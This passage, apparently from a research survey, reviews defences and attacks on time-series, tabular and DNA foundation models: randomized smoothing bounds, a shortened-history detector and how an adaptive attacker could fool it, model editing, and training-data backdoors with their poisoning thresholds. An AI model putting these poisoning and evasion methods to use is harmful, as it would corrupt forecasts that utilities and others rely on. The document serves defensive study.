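Robustness learned on photographs may not carry over to time series drawn as grey stripes, mainly because the stripes look nothing like photographs and the model would have learned to resist attacks only on photographs. Transfer between sets of photographs is easier. In 2019 Ali Shafahi and colleagues found that a robust image classifier kept much of its robustness on a new image dataset when they retrained only its final layer. A test of transfer to time series would also have to compare errors on clean series.

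The nearest published experiment goes in the opposite direction, from a numeric signal to images. In *Limited but consistent gains in adversarial robustness by co-training object recognition models with human EEG* (2024), Manshan Guo and colleagues trained image classifiers both to name the object in a picture and to predict the EEG of people looking at it. The idea is that small changes that fool a network don't usually fool people, so a network that also has to match human brain activity might learn more robust features.

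The classifiers became harder to attack, and those that predicted the EEG better tended to gain more, but the gains were small. They also came from using EEG as an extra training target, not from reusing robust weights, so they provide little evidence about whether a robust image model would make a robust forecaster.

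## Noise, detection and repair as defences after training

A company that buys forecasts from TimeGPT doesn't have the model's weights, so it can't fine-tune the model against attacks. It can still average the forecasts over noisy copies of the input, look for signs that someone has altered the input, or try to repair it. Someone who has the weights can also edit a small part of the trained model to undo the effect of an attack.

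### How smoothing limits an attack

Randomised smoothing adds random noise to the input many times, runs the model on each noisy copy and averages the results. For a model $f$, the smoothed forecast is

$$g(x) = \mathbb{E}\,[f(x+e)], \qquad e \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I),$$

where $\sigma$ is the noise level. The method comes from image classification. Yoon and colleagues, in *Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting*, adapted it to forecasting in 2022.

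An attacker who changes the input moves the whole cloud of noisy copies. If the move is short compared with $\sigma$, the old and new clouds mostly overlap, so the average forecast can't change much. Suppose every forecast lies between 0 and $M$. A change of Euclidean length $d$ then moves the smoothed forecast by at most

$$M\Big(2\,\Phi\Big(\frac{d}{2\sigma}\Big) - 1\Big),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. The factor in brackets is the share of one cloud that doesn't overlap with the other. The formula follows from a lemma that Yoon and colleagues use in their proofs.

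This guarantee holds for any model and any attack of the given length, including adaptive attacks, so gradient masking can't create a false impression of safety. But the guaranteed limit is often too loose to be useful, as the table shows for forecasts between 0 and 100 and a noise level of 1.

| Change to the input | Length $d$ | Largest possible shift |
|---|---|---|
| One value by 0.5 | 0.5 | 20 |
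| 128 values by 0.1 | 1.13 | 43 |
| 512 values by 0.1 | 2.26 | 74 |
| 128 values by 0.5 | 5.66 | 99.5 |

A guarantee that the forecast will move by no more than 74 on a scale of 100 is nearly useless. More noise would tighten the guarantee but also obscure the data. On one reading, the smallest attack budget in the tests by Zhang and colleagues allows 32 values to move by a quarter of a standard deviation each, which is a Euclidean length of 1.41 standard deviations. Guaranteeing a forecast shift below a fifth of the range against that attack would take noise of about 2.8 standard deviations on every value, enough to hide a daily cycle.

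The limit is tighter when the smoothed forecast is near one end of its range. *Fortifying Time Series* (2026), a paper on anomaly detection, uses a version that accounts for this. If the smoothed forecast is 10, an input change of length 0.5 can move it no lower than 4 and no higher than 22.

More information about the model helps too. Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, measure how much the forecasts vary across the noisy copies. If their variance is $C$, the shift is at most

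$$\sqrt{C\,\big(e^{d^2/\sigma^2}-1\big)}.$$

With a standard deviation of 10 across the copies and the same noise level, a change of length 0.5 can move the forecast by at most 5.3, compared with 20 under the simpler formula. Including the gradient of the smoothed model tightens the limit further, to 4.1 if the gradient has length 5. But the exponential in the variance formula grows quickly, so for the change to 512 values the limit is 129, which is more than the whole range. Zhang and Frank tested their method on predicting the rotation of handwritten digits, not on time series.

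Newer forecasters predict quantiles, so a limit on the mean alone isn't enough. The main theorem of Yoon and colleagues covers the whole predicted distribution and, for very small input changes, limits how far its quantiles move on average. If the smoothed forecast is a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$, the limit is about $s\,d/\sigma$. With $s = 10$, $\sigma = 1$ and $d = 0.1$, the quantiles move by at most about 1 on average.

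They show that such a limit exists for every input by assuming that the model's mean forecast never exceeds some fixed value. A forecaster that rescales its input breaks this assumption, because its forecasts grow in proportion to the history. The user could restore the assumption by clipping forecasts to a plausible range, such as one set by the capacity of a power line.

Smoothing also does nothing for a linear forecaster, because the noise averages out and the smoothed forecast equals the original. An attacker who changes every value by 0.1 could still move the forecast of the toy model with 128 weights of size 0.05 by 0.64. Smoothing helps only where the model's response curves or jumps. If large models are vulnerable mainly because they add up many small, roughly linear responses, smoothing does little to protect them.

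### What smoothing costs in accuracy

Yoon and colleagues tested smoothing on DeepAR, a small recurrent network they trained on each dataset. They add noise in proportion to each reading, so at a level of 0.5 a typical reading changes by half its value. They measure an attack's size as the square root of the sum of squared proportional changes. An attack of size 1 could change all 96 past values of a traffic series by about 10% each. The table shows the error of the first forecast step as a share of the actual values. The smoothing noise level is 0.5 for traffic and exchange rates and 0.1 for electricity.

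| Data and attack size | No defence | Smoothing | Noise in training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, no attack | 0.146 | 0.196 | 0.149 | 0.186 |
| Traffic, 0.4 | 0.342 | 0.321 | 0.265 | 0.278 |
| Traffic, 1.0 | 0.561 | 0.489 | 0.548 | 0.520 |
| Exchange rates, no attack | 0.008 | 0.015 | 0.013 | 0.014 |
| Exchange rates, 0.6 | 0.178 | 0.154 | 0.064 | 0.063 |
| Electricity, no attack | 0.071 | 0.066 | 0.069 | 0.065 |
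| Electricity, 0.6 | 0.472 | 0.474 | 0.239 | 0.241 |

Smoothing reduced the error under the stronger attacks on traffic and exchange rates by about 13%. The price was a third more error on clean traffic data and nearly twice as much on clean exchange rates. On electricity, it made almost no difference under attack. Training on noisy data usually helped much more, but a user of a finished foundation model can't do that without retraining it. (On DeepVAR, adversarial training also resisted the stronger attacks better than smoothing did.)

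The guarantee is too weak to explain these gains. It allows a shift of 68% of the range for an attack of size 1 and noise of 0.5, and 99.7% for the electricity test. The gains are therefore only as reliable as the attack used to measure them. Yoon and colleagues apparently ran that attack on the smoothed model itself, using 100 sampled futures, so it was adaptive to that extent.

They also designed a version for time series where an attacker falsifies only the newest reading. It adds noise only to that reading. When the attacker doubled the newest exchange rate, the later forecasts moved by 15.0% without the defence and 10.1% with it. When the reading was genuine, the forecasts moved by 0.3% without the defence and 2.4% with it.

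Accuracy drops because the model must forecast from inputs unlike its training data. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) gives the same explanation for image classifiers and describes training on noisy images as the usual remedy.

Another option is to choose more realistic noise. Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) did this in *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction*, for models that predict where a car will go from its recent positions. Independent noise on each position produces a jagged path that no car could drive, so they also tried adding noise to the car's control inputs, such as acceleration, and recomputing the path.

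The results depend heavily on the model. At roundabouts, the ADAPT model had an average error of 0.54 metres on clean data. Position noise of 0.25 metres raised this to 1.50 metres, while comparable control noise lowered it to 0.49. Control noise also reduced ADAPT's error under the largest attack from 0.75 to 0.57 metres. For another model, Trajectron++, position noise worked better. It cut the error under the smallest attack from 4.99 to 1.41 metres, but raised the clean error from 0.12 to 0.34. The highest level of control noise raised Trajectron++'s error under the same attack from 4.99 to 10.60 metres.

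A forecaster of electricity demand might likewise do better with noise that varies smoothly over time. Yoon and colleagues point out that their theorem still applies if the user converts the series into another form, such as its frequencies, before adding the noise. The guarantee then covers changes that are small in that form.

### Whether anyone has certified a foundation model

No one appears to have published a guarantee of this kind for a time series foundation model. One is mathematically possible, since smoothing needs only the model's outputs and would work even on TimeGPT. At about a cent per call, averaging the forecasts for 100 noisy copies of the input would cost about a dollar. But this gives only an estimate of the true average, and a valid guarantee would have to allow for the error. If forecasts range from 0 to 100, the standard error could be as high as 5.

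In *Boosting Certified Robustness for Time Series Classification with Efficient Self-Ensemble*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2024) found that smoothing performed only modestly on the related task of time-series classification, and sometimes failed to protect against PGD attacks. They improved it by training a model on noisy series with randomly hidden values, then averaging its outputs over several fixed patterns of hidden values. This works much like averaging several models but requires training only one.

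Smoothing has problems on tables too, even though rows are short. CAA, the attack that Djilani and colleagues used on TabPFN and TabICL, can move a row by a distance of up to 0.5. With noise of 0.5 on every column, smoothing would limit the resulting change in the predicted probability to 38 percentage points, which could still flip many decisions. If the columns run from 0 to 1, that much noise would also obscure most of the data. It could break rules that link columns, and it makes no sense for categories.

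A stronger guarantee still wouldn't make a forecaster secure. *Position* (2025) argues that certified robustness does not yet imply security for models in general. A forecaster's guarantee compares the forecast under attack with the smoothed forecast on clean data, which may itself be wrong. An attacker who controls a sensor also doesn't have to stay within the certified length.

### Detecting attacks with shortened inputs

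Instead of trying to forecast well from an altered history, a user could try to recognise that someone has altered it. Ma and colleagues built a detector that makes use of the fact that foundation models accept histories of different lengths. It works as follows:

1. Split the history into shorter ones, for example by putting the odd-numbered readings in one and the even-numbered readings in the other.
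2. Run the forecaster on each.
3. Compute the correlation between the forecasts.
4. Raise an alarm if the correlation is below a threshold.

One detection method compares the forecast from the full history with the forecast after half the readings are removed. An attacker computes the perturbation for the full history, so removing readings should disrupt its effect. A clean series keeps its daily cycle and trend, so its two forecasts should agree. The threshold for agreement is set using only clean data. In one test it was 0.915, the second-lowest correlation between the two forecasts among 66 clean histories. Image researchers have also looked for predictions that change when they modify the input, but shortening the history is specific to time series.

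Ma and colleagues tested the detector on the energy data they had used for their attacks. The ranges below are for DGA, the query attack by Liu et al., and cover three datasets and, for TimeGPT, several ways of shortening the history.

| Forecaster | Attacks missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| TimeGPT | 0% to 7.3% | 0% to 5.2% |
| Time-LLM | 0.9% to 8.7% | 1.0% to 7.2% |
| TimesFM 2.0 | 0% to 1.9% | 0% to 3.9% |

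Gradient attacks on TimesFM were no better at evading the detector. On the Illinois data, it caught every one-step attack and missed 1% of PGD attacks, with 3.9% false alarms. Of the 21 missed attacks that the paper lists, 7 did not make the forecast worse, but others did serious damage, including one that raised the error from 0.406 to 1.245.

At a false-alarm rate of 3.9%, a utility that forecasts every hour would get about one false alarm a day. If one input in 1,000 were an attack, there would be about 39 false alarms for each attack. False alarms would do less harm if an alarm triggered only a mild response, such as a switch to a simpler forecast.

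The bigger problem is that the detector never faced an attack designed to beat it. Ma and colleagues describe one test as adaptive, in which the attacker changes only 40% of the readings. The detector missed 1.0% of these attacks, compared with 1.9% of the ordinary ones. But the attack makes no attempt to keep the forecasts from the shortened histories consistent. An attacker who knew about the detector could minimise

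$$\big\|f(x+\delta) - y'\big\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i \big\|f(S_i(x+\delta)) - y'_i\big\|^2,$$

where $S_i$ extracts the $i$-th shortened history, $y'$ is the false forecast the attacker wants, $y'_i$ is the same false forecast at the matching times, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two goals. If the attack succeeds, all the forecasts are wrong in the same way and the detector stays silent.

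Ma and colleagues argue that the defender can choose the shortening method at random. This would make the attack harder, but the attacker could average the gradient over the possible choices, as Athalye and colleagues did against randomised image defences.

Some attacks should get past the detector without any optimisation. If an attacker multiplies the whole history by 1.09, as in the scaling attack that Anand and Pappas used on Spacetime, every shortened history grows by the same 9%. The forecasts made from them should grow by 9% too, and correlation ignores level and scale, so the detector should miss the change. A slow drift added to the history should also survive in every shortened version. The detector looks best suited to catching jagged perturbations, which PGD tends to produce.

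Other researchers use a foundation model as the detector. *Attack Detection using Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) uses TimesFM to forecast a physical system's sensor readings, as a second check for attacks designed to fool a conventional detector. TimesFM doesn't need a model of the system, but it forecasts each sensor separately, so it can't use the relationships between sensors. An attacker who can gradually alter the history that TimesFM forecasts from may be able to exploit the forecaster's weaknesses to avoid detection.

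### Detecting, repairing and auditing

A detector that only raises an alarm leaves the user without a forecast. Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) try to solve this in *Detect, Repair and Audit* with a system for electricity networks that also repairs suspicious inputs. Several of them worked on the earlier detector.

Its detector combines six small models, each using one type of evidence. One uses the time and date, and another uses statistics of the forecast, such as its peaks and trend. Two others use a test that requires no future readings. The forecaster predicts the later part of the recorded history from the earlier part, and the system compares this prediction with the actual readings. A seventh model combines their results and accepts or rejects the input. All seven are trained together by reinforcement learning on examples labelled as clean or attacked.

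The best version, built around Time-LLM, had F1 scores between 0.92 and 1.00. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of alarms that are real attacks and the share of attacks that raise an alarm. With TimesFM 2.5, the scores under DGA were only 0.78 to 0.94. Half of the test inputs were attacks, so a detector that always raised an alarm would score 0.67. Shi and colleagues' commercial baseline, TimeGPT's built-in anomaly detection, is a weak comparison because it scored no more than 0.32.

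The simpler detector may be better for TimesFM. On the Romanian electricity data, it made no errors with TimesFM 2.0, while the new detector scored about 0.78 with TimesFM 2.5. The versions of TimesFM and the test inputs differ, so only a direct comparison could settle this. The reinforcement learning adds little. An ordinary neural network that combined the same evidence scored 0.951, compared with 0.965 for the best version in that test.

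### Repairing the input with wavelets

When the detector rejects an input, the system tries to remove the perturbation. It splits the series into one slow component and four faster ones, using a wavelet transform. Then it shrinks each coefficient $c$ of the faster components,

$$c \;\rightarrow\; \text{sgn}(c)\,\max(|c|-\lambda,\,0),$$

and puts the series back together. With $\lambda = 2$, a coefficient of 5 becomes 3 and one of 1.5 becomes 0. This is a standard way to remove noise from a signal.

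The system chooses $\lambda$ in a new way. It searches up to 10,000 clean stretches of the same customer's history for the one closest to the suspicious input, then sets a separate $\lambda$ for each fast component to bring the repaired series as close as possible to that stretch. If no stretch is close enough, it skips the repair and uses a simple forecast that carries past values forward.

Shi and colleagues report that repair reduces the squared distance between the input and its clean version by up to 83%. They divide this distance by the variation of the clean series around its own mean, so a flat line at that mean would score 1. After repair, the average score was still above 1 in all six tests, meaning that the repaired input was, on average, further from the clean series than a flat line would have been. On the Illinois data, for example, repair lowered the score under DGA from 2.42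 to 1.58. A few nearly constant series may distort these averages.

The forecasts matter more than the inputs, and repair did little for TimesFM's forecasts on the Illinois and Romanian data. It reduced the squared distance between the forecasts under DGA and the clean forecasts by only 10% and 9% respectively, compared with 45% for individual customers. Repair helped Time-LLM more, with reductions of 39% to 63%.

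Repair can also do harm, especially when the detector rejects a genuine input. In ordinary conditions, it made the forecast more than 1% worse in 2.1% of cases. This rose to 9.7% during rare events, such as a heatwave or a sudden factory closure, when an operator most needs a good forecast. During these events, the system found a close enough match in the customer's history for only 55% of rejected inputs.

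Detection and repair took 8 milliseconds on average and 14.5 at most, fast enough to meet the 16-millisecond limit that Shi and colleagues take from an industry standard for substations.

They assume an attacker who knows how the defence works but not its exact settings. But neither of the attacks they ran, DGA and GenIAS (a generator of realistic anomalies), takes the defence into account. They also trained the detector on labelled attacks, so its scores may not carry over to a new kind of attack. A slow perturbation would be an obvious one to test, since the wavelet repair leaves the slow component unchanged. Fre-CW, an attack by Feng and colleagues that discourages changes to the input's frequencies, would be a good starting point.

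The auditing part addresses a different threat. A language-model agent, Claude Code, searches the logs of grid equipment for signs of attacks such as malicious commands or forged measurements. It must cite a matching log entry for every alarm, and a person decides how to respond. After seeing some examples, it found 14 of 18 attacks and raised 5 false alarms over 30 days, compared with 11 attacks and 8 false alarms for a set of fixed rules. The audit could help explain how someone tampered with the data, but it doesn't make the forecaster more robust.

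### Editing one layer of TimesFM

The last approach repairs the model instead of the input. In the San José State University project on TimesFM 2.5, Achar used rank-one model editing, a technique originally developed to change a single fact a language model has learned, such as the city where a landmark stands, without retraining the model.

The first step is to find a suitable layer by causal tracing. The researcher runs the model on the clean and the attacked history, copies internal values from the clean run into the attacked run at one layer at a time, and checks how much of the clean forecast returns. The second step changes one weight matrix $W$ in the chosen layer. If the attacked history produces the internal vector $k$ at that point, and the output $v^*$ would restore the clean forecast, the edit is

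$$W' = W + \frac{(v^* - Wk)\,u^\top}{u^\top k}.$$

Multiplying $W'$ by $k$ gives exactly $v^*$. The vector $u$ determines which other inputs the edit affects, and is chosen to keep the effect on typical inputs as small as possible.

Achar reports that the edit reduced the squared error under PGD by a factor of 96 to 860 on four electricity series. The square root of that error fell by a factor of about 10 to 29. Forecasts from clean inputs barely changed. Nagabhushan's companion project used the same method and reduced the squared error by a factor of 26.

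These large factors are less impressive because making the edit requires the clean history, since its target is the clean forecast. An operator who has the clean history could run the unedited model on it. The edit is useful only if it also protects against attacks on histories that the operator hasn't seen in clean form.

There is a little evidence that the edit generalises. Achar found that the same edit also repaired forecasts under two other gradient attacks, at several budgets, and concluded that the correction is structural. But all three attacks follow the sign of the same gradient, so they are likely to produce similar perturbations on a given history. A better test would apply the edit made for one customer's electricity use to attacks on another customer's.

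Making a new edit for every attack might gradually damage the model. Nagabhushan tested this by applying several edits in a row and by trying a related method that makes many edits at once, but the abstract doesn't give the results. There may also be no single layer to repair, because in the tracing experiments, copying the model's main internal state from the clean run at nearly any layer restored the forecast. One type of sublayer mattered most in the upper middle of the network, but the peak was broad.

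Neither abstract mentions attacking the model again after the edit, which is the most important test. A rank-one edit changes how the layer responds along a single direction. In a layer with 1,000 inputs, the response along the other 999 directions stays the same, and PGD could search those for a new perturbation as easily as it found the first. Adversarial fine-tuning deals with this by computing new attacks as the weights change. Model editing could do the same by repeatedly attacking and editing the model until new attacks fail or forecasts on clean data get worse.

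## Triggers planted in training data

In the attacks described so far, the attacker searches for inputs on which an unmodified model fails. To plant a backdoor, an attacker instead tampers with the training data or the training process so that the model responds to a trigger. The model behaves normally until the trigger appears, so tests on clean data won't reveal the backdoor. Once the model is trained, the attacker needs no gradients or queries, because the weights already contain the harmful response.

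Training on poisoned data amounts to solving

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in \mathcal{D}_c}\,\ell\big(f_\theta(x),y\big) \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{(x',y')\in \mathcal{D}_p}\,\ell\big(f_\theta(x'),y'\big),$$

where $\mathcal{D}_c$ holds the clean examples and $\mathcal{D}_p$ the poisoned ones, in which $x'$ contains the trigger and $y'$ is the output the attacker wants. Adversarial training offers no obvious protection here, because it would teach the model the false outputs of any poisoned examples already in the dataset.

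### Public data and shared weights

Developers of foundation models collect data from many public sources and can't check every series or sequence, whereas a utility that trains a small forecaster on its own meter readings can control who handles the data. DNA is an extreme case, because public repositories accept submissions from many laboratories and nobody can tell by eye that a sequence is wrong. *Poisoning the Genome* cites an estimate by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues that about $60 would have been enough to poison 0.01% of some datasets collected from the web.

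A poisoned model reaches everyone who downloads its weights, and its backdoor may survive when a user adapts the model to a new task. BackTransfer, a 2022 attack on pretrained time series classifiers, carried over to the models that users built from those classifiers.

Tabular foundation models that learn from artificial tables, such as TabICLv2, are less exposed during pretraining, because an attacker would have to tamper with the program that generates the tables or with the released weights.

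### A planted shape instead of a planted class

In an image classifier, a backdoor typically maps every picture containing the trigger to one class, such as "speed limit". A forecaster has no classes, so the attacker makes the trigger produce a chosen shape in the forecast, such as a false peak in traffic over the next hour. The attacker can also choose which series' forecasts show the shape and leave the others accurate.

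BackTime, which Xiao Lin and colleagues published in 2024, was the first such attack on models that forecast several series together. The attacker changes only the training data. *TIMEGUARD* (Nguyen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested the attack on three small forecasters with data from 358 road sensors, altering 30% of the sensors around 3% of the time steps. When the trigger appeared, forecasts from FEDformer and SimpleTM differed from the attacker's planted shape by an average of 10.8 and 9.1. Their ordinary forecasts missed the real traffic by 16.1 and 17.3, so both models followed the planted shape more closely than they predicted traffic. The third model, TimesNet, followed the shape less closely, with an error of 22.7.

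BackTime was designed for forecasts of up to 12 steps. *BadTime* (Xiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to 720 steps, again with small forecasters trained on one dataset at a time. Across 42 combinations of model and dataset, with a horizon of 96 steps, models without a backdoor had an average error of 0.725 against the attacker's target. BackTime lowered this only to 0.673, while BadTime lowered it to 0.288 and raised the error on clean data by 0.7%. In a test on one model at 720 steps, BadTime's error against the target was 0.505, about the same as the model's ordinary forecasting error.

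The comparison favours BadTime because its attacker controls the whole training process, as a dishonest cloud provider might, and can give the poisoned examples extra weight. When Xiang and colleagues used the ordinary training objective in one test, the attack lost about half its effect. An attack by someone who can only add false records to a public dataset would be closer to that weaker version.

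Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Immediate Activation*, describe a backdoor that takes effect after a delay, which can differ from one series to another. In their example, an attacker activates the backdoor in a traffic model at 18:00. The model then forecasts false congestion on the detour routes at 18:30, on the main road at 19:00 and around metro stations at 20:30. An operator who looked for tampering just before the false congestion would miss the trigger. However, Xiang and colleagues list the attack's horizon as 12 steps. If the sensors report every five minutes, that is only one hour, which is shorter than the longest delay in the example.

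### Thirteen defences from classification

Nguyen and colleagues tested directly whether backdoor defences carry over from classification to forecasting. They adapted thirteen defences, changing as little as possible, and ran them against several attacks. Ten of the thirteen act before, during or after training. The table shows results for these ten and for TimeGuard, the method that Nguyen and colleagues propose, on the road-sensor data, averaged over the three small forecasters. An effective defence keeps the clean error low and the distance from the attacker's target high. The "random" attack uses one fixed random trigger.

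| Defence | What it does | Clean error (BackTime) | Distance from target (BackTime) | Distance from target (random) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 17.6 | 14.2 | 17.8 |
| Spectral | Removes outliers from the training data | 18.7 | 15.2 | 18.4 |
| TED | Removes outliers, judged across layers | 18.6 | 14.0 | 20.1 |
| TED++ | Refines TED | 18.6 | 14.5 | 19.2 |
| ABL | Unlearns examples that the model learned suspiciously fast | 18.8 | 14.5 | 19.1 |
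| ESTI | Separates suspicious examples by their loss | 19.2 | 15.9 | 17.2 |
| PDB | Plants a harmless backdoor of the defender's own | 19.0 | 22.4 | 54.7 |
| Fine-tuning | Trains further on clean data | 18.9 | 18.2 | 30.9 |
| Fine-pruning | Removes units that clean data rarely activate, then fine-tunes | 18.7 | 19.7 | 31.6 |
| NAD | Fine-tunes towards a cleaned copy of the model | 18.6 | 18.2 | 26.8 |
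| IMS | Learns which units to switch off | 18.4 | 14.4 | 17.7 |
| TimeGuard | Trains only on the series and periods it trusts | 18.0 | 39.3 | 104.7 |

Six of the ten adapted defences had almost no effect. The four that helped all need some data the defender knows is clean, which is expensive to obtain for time series because experts have to inspect it. PDB, the best of them, trains the model to shift its forecast by a known amount whenever the defender's own trigger is present. The defender then adds that trigger to every input and subtracts the shift from the forecast. The version tested also assumed that the defender knows the length of the attacker's trigger, which Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic.

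The averages hide large differences between models. Under BackTime, fine-tuning increased the distance between FEDformer's forecasts and the target from 10.8 to 17.8 and raised its clean error by 2%. For TimesNet, the distance rose only from 22.7 to 23.5, and the clean error rose by 18%.

The other three defences are designed to detect triggered inputs at prediction time. The best, TeCo, had an average AUC of 0.55 in the main tests, where random guessing would give 0.5. Another, STRIP, increased the time for 200 forecasts from 2.5 seconds to 278 seconds.

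### Why most of them fell short

Nguyen and colleagues give two main reasons. The first is that a poisoned example is mostly clean. An image defence keeps or discards a whole picture, but here the attacker alters only some of the series in each example, so the unaltered series dominate any measure of whether the example looks odd.

The second concerns the loss during training. ABL and ESTI rely on image classifiers learning poisoned examples unusually quickly. In forecasting, the losses on clean and poisoned examples became similar within a few passes through the data. Overlap between examples also makes the two kinds harder to tell apart. With 12 past and 12 future steps, each reading appears in up to 24 training examples, many of which contain only part of the trigger or the planted shape.

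Some of the failures may instead come from how the defences were adapted. Spectral and TED compare each example with others of the same class. Forecasts have no classes, so Nguyen and colleagues grouped the examples with a clustering algorithm. Poor groups would make either defence look worse than it is. They also left out defences that need a list of possible labels, because no sensible adaptation exists. Methods that retrain the model on clean data are easier to carry over because they don't depend on classes.

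### What TimeGuard achieves

TimeGuard selects which series to learn from in each training example. It starts with a small trusted set, chosen by two tests. The first trains a model to reconstruct the past from the future and keeps the examples it reconstructs well, because the planted link is meant to run only from past to future. The second drops examples that closely resemble many others, since poisoned examples share a trigger and a shape. TimeGuard then gradually expands the trusted set to half of the data, adding examples that are distinctive and easy to forecast.

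Removing the series-by-series decision weakened the defence most. The distance from BackTime's target fell from 39.3 to 14.9, almost the same as with no defence. Removing the backward test made little difference.

Nguyen and colleagues support the similarity test with a theorem about a simplified model, which forecasts by averaging the training examples most similar to the input. The distance between its forecast $\hat y(x)$ and the attacker's target $T(x)$ is at most

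$$\frac{N_{\text{bg}}\,M\,\varepsilon}{N_{\text{p}}\,e^{-\gamma\sigma^2}} + L\,\sigma.$$

$N_{\text{p}}$ is the number of poisoned examples, $N_{\text{bg}}$ is the number of other examples, and $\sigma$ measures how far the poisoned inputs lie from the triggered one. The triggered input's similarity to the other examples is at most $\varepsilon$, and $M$, $\gamma$ and $L$ are constants. A small $\sigma$ makes the limit small, so tightly clustered poison helps an attack succeed. But the defence depends on attacks needing clustered poison, and an upper limit can't show that they do.

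An adaptive attack is therefore the more important test. Nguyen and colleagues, who designed TimeGuard, modified BackTime to make the poisoned examples less alike and to pass the backward test. Against undefended models, the modified attack was almost as accurate as the original, with a distance from the target of 15.3 instead of 14.2. Against TimeGuard, the distance fell from 39.3 to 30.6. The defence still helped, but its benefit shrank by about two fifths in this first attempt to evade it.

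The scores from Nguyen and colleagues should also be read with caution, because they treat any increase in distance from the target as an improvement. Once a forecast is as far from the target as a clean model's would be, moving it further is no improvement, and the forecast could be badly wrong in another direction. Xiang and colleagues use a better scale, on which 100% means the repaired model is as far from the target as a model that never had the backdoor.

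According to the abstract, TimeGuard keeps the clean error within 5% of the undefended model's. This is true on the road-sensor data, but on electricity-transformer data the clean error rose by 8% to 18%, depending on the attack. Under BackTime on the transformer data, TimeGuard's average distance was no better than PDB's (1.44 against 1.42), and plain fine-tuning of FEDformer beat both averages with 1.70. TimeGuard has the advantage of needing no clean data, but it took 1.6 times as long as ordinary training on the 358 sensors and 3.5 times as long on a dataset with 2,352.

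### When someone else trained the model

Only whoever trains the model can use TimeGuard. A customer of a dishonest cloud provider, as in BadTime, or a user who downloads trained weights has to repair the model after training. Xiang and colleagues tested three ways to do this on TimesNet. The table shows how much of the backdoor each method removed, measured on their scale and given as a range over three datasets.

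| Repair | With 5% of the training data | With 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Pruning | 13% to 34% | 12% to 34% |
| Fine-tuning | 18% to 52% | 86% to 95% |
| Fine-pruning | 21% to 68% | 62% to 98% |

A customer who has half of the training data and the computing power to use it has little reason to outsource the training. In every case the error on clean data stayed close to that of a model without a backdoor, so it can't be used to tell whether the repair worked. These results suggest that users of foundation models can't rely on brief fine-tuning on their own data to remove a backdoor.

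### Poisoned DNA models

The evidence from foundation models themselves comes from DNA models. *Poisoning the Genome* (March 2026) tests poisoning during pretraining and fine-tuning. Its pretraining tests use a small, 100-million-parameter version of Evo 2 and the 800-million-parameter GENERator. Both models continue a DNA sequence one token at a time. The poisoned sequences trained them to produce a fixed, meaningless stretch of DNA after a short trigger.

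No trigger worked when poisoned sequences made up less than about 0.35% of the training data. Five of the six combinations of model and trigger worked more than 90% of the time by the time the share reached 1%. Performance on sequences without the trigger did not measurably change. The four backdoors that the study reports in detail still worked 26% to 86% of the time when one letter of the trigger was changed.

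The sixth combination failed even at 2%. GENERator reads DNA in blocks of six letters, and this trigger ended in the third most common block in the data. The 31 million ordinary uses of that block far outnumbered the roughly 27,000 poisoned examples. A defender could narrow a search for triggers by skipping those that end in common blocks, since they are unlikely to work.

An attacker would probably need more poison than these thresholds suggest, because the poison was concentrated towards the end of training, when little clean data remained to dilute it. Nobody knows yet whether the share of poisoned data or the number of poisoned examples matters for DNA models. In the small Evo 2, 0.69% was about 20,000 sequences, or 160 million letters. In a training set of a trillion letters, 0.69% would be about 7 billion letters, but 20,000 sequences of the same length would be less than 0.02%. For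 language models, Alexandra Souly and colleagues found in 2025 that about 250 poisoned documents were enough whatever the size of the model.

Planting a trigger was easier through fine-tuning. In the 7-billion-parameter Evo 2, poisoning 1.7% of the fine-tuning sequences made the trigger work 12% of the time, and poisoning 3.4% made it work 76% of the time. The model never showed the planted behaviour on sequences without the trigger.

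Another experiment left Evo 2 itself unchanged and falsified the labels used to train a small classifier on its output. The classifier predicts which variants of the cancer gene BRCA1 are harmful. Reversing every label in one region of the gene lowered the classifier's AUC there from 0.85 to 0.42, which is worse than guessing, but this required falsifying 48% of all the labels. Reversing a tenth of the region's labels lowered the AUC only to 0.83.

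The study tested no defences. It recommends tracking where training data comes from and checking its integrity, which would help only if the false sequences hadn't already entered a trusted repository.

### Forecasting and tabular foundation models

Neither Nguyen and colleagues nor Xiang and colleagues poisoned a model like TimesFM or Chronos. Nguyen and colleagues report results for what they call time series foundation models, but these are forecasters that AutoTimes builds from language models. They poisoned the traffic data used to adapt these models, but the original pretraining was clean. Under the BackTime attack, forecasts from a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model were only 6.0 away from the attacker's target, closer than those from any of the three main small forecasters. The TimeGuard defence raised the distance to 32.8, while error on clean data rose by 2%. The large pretrained model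 therefore gave no protection against poison added during adaptation, but TimeGuard still worked on it.

TimeGuard would be harder to use when pretraining a forecaster. It compares training examples with one another, which takes far more computation on a huge collection. Public collections may also contain many near-copies of the same series, which the similarity test could wrongly flag as poisoned.

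For tabular models, the closest equivalent is Alparslan's attack with false context rows, each of which affects little beyond the one prediction it targets. A true backdoor would affect any row that contained the trigger. An attacker might create one by giving several context rows the same unusual value and the same wrong label. Deleting those rows would then remove the backdoor without retraining.
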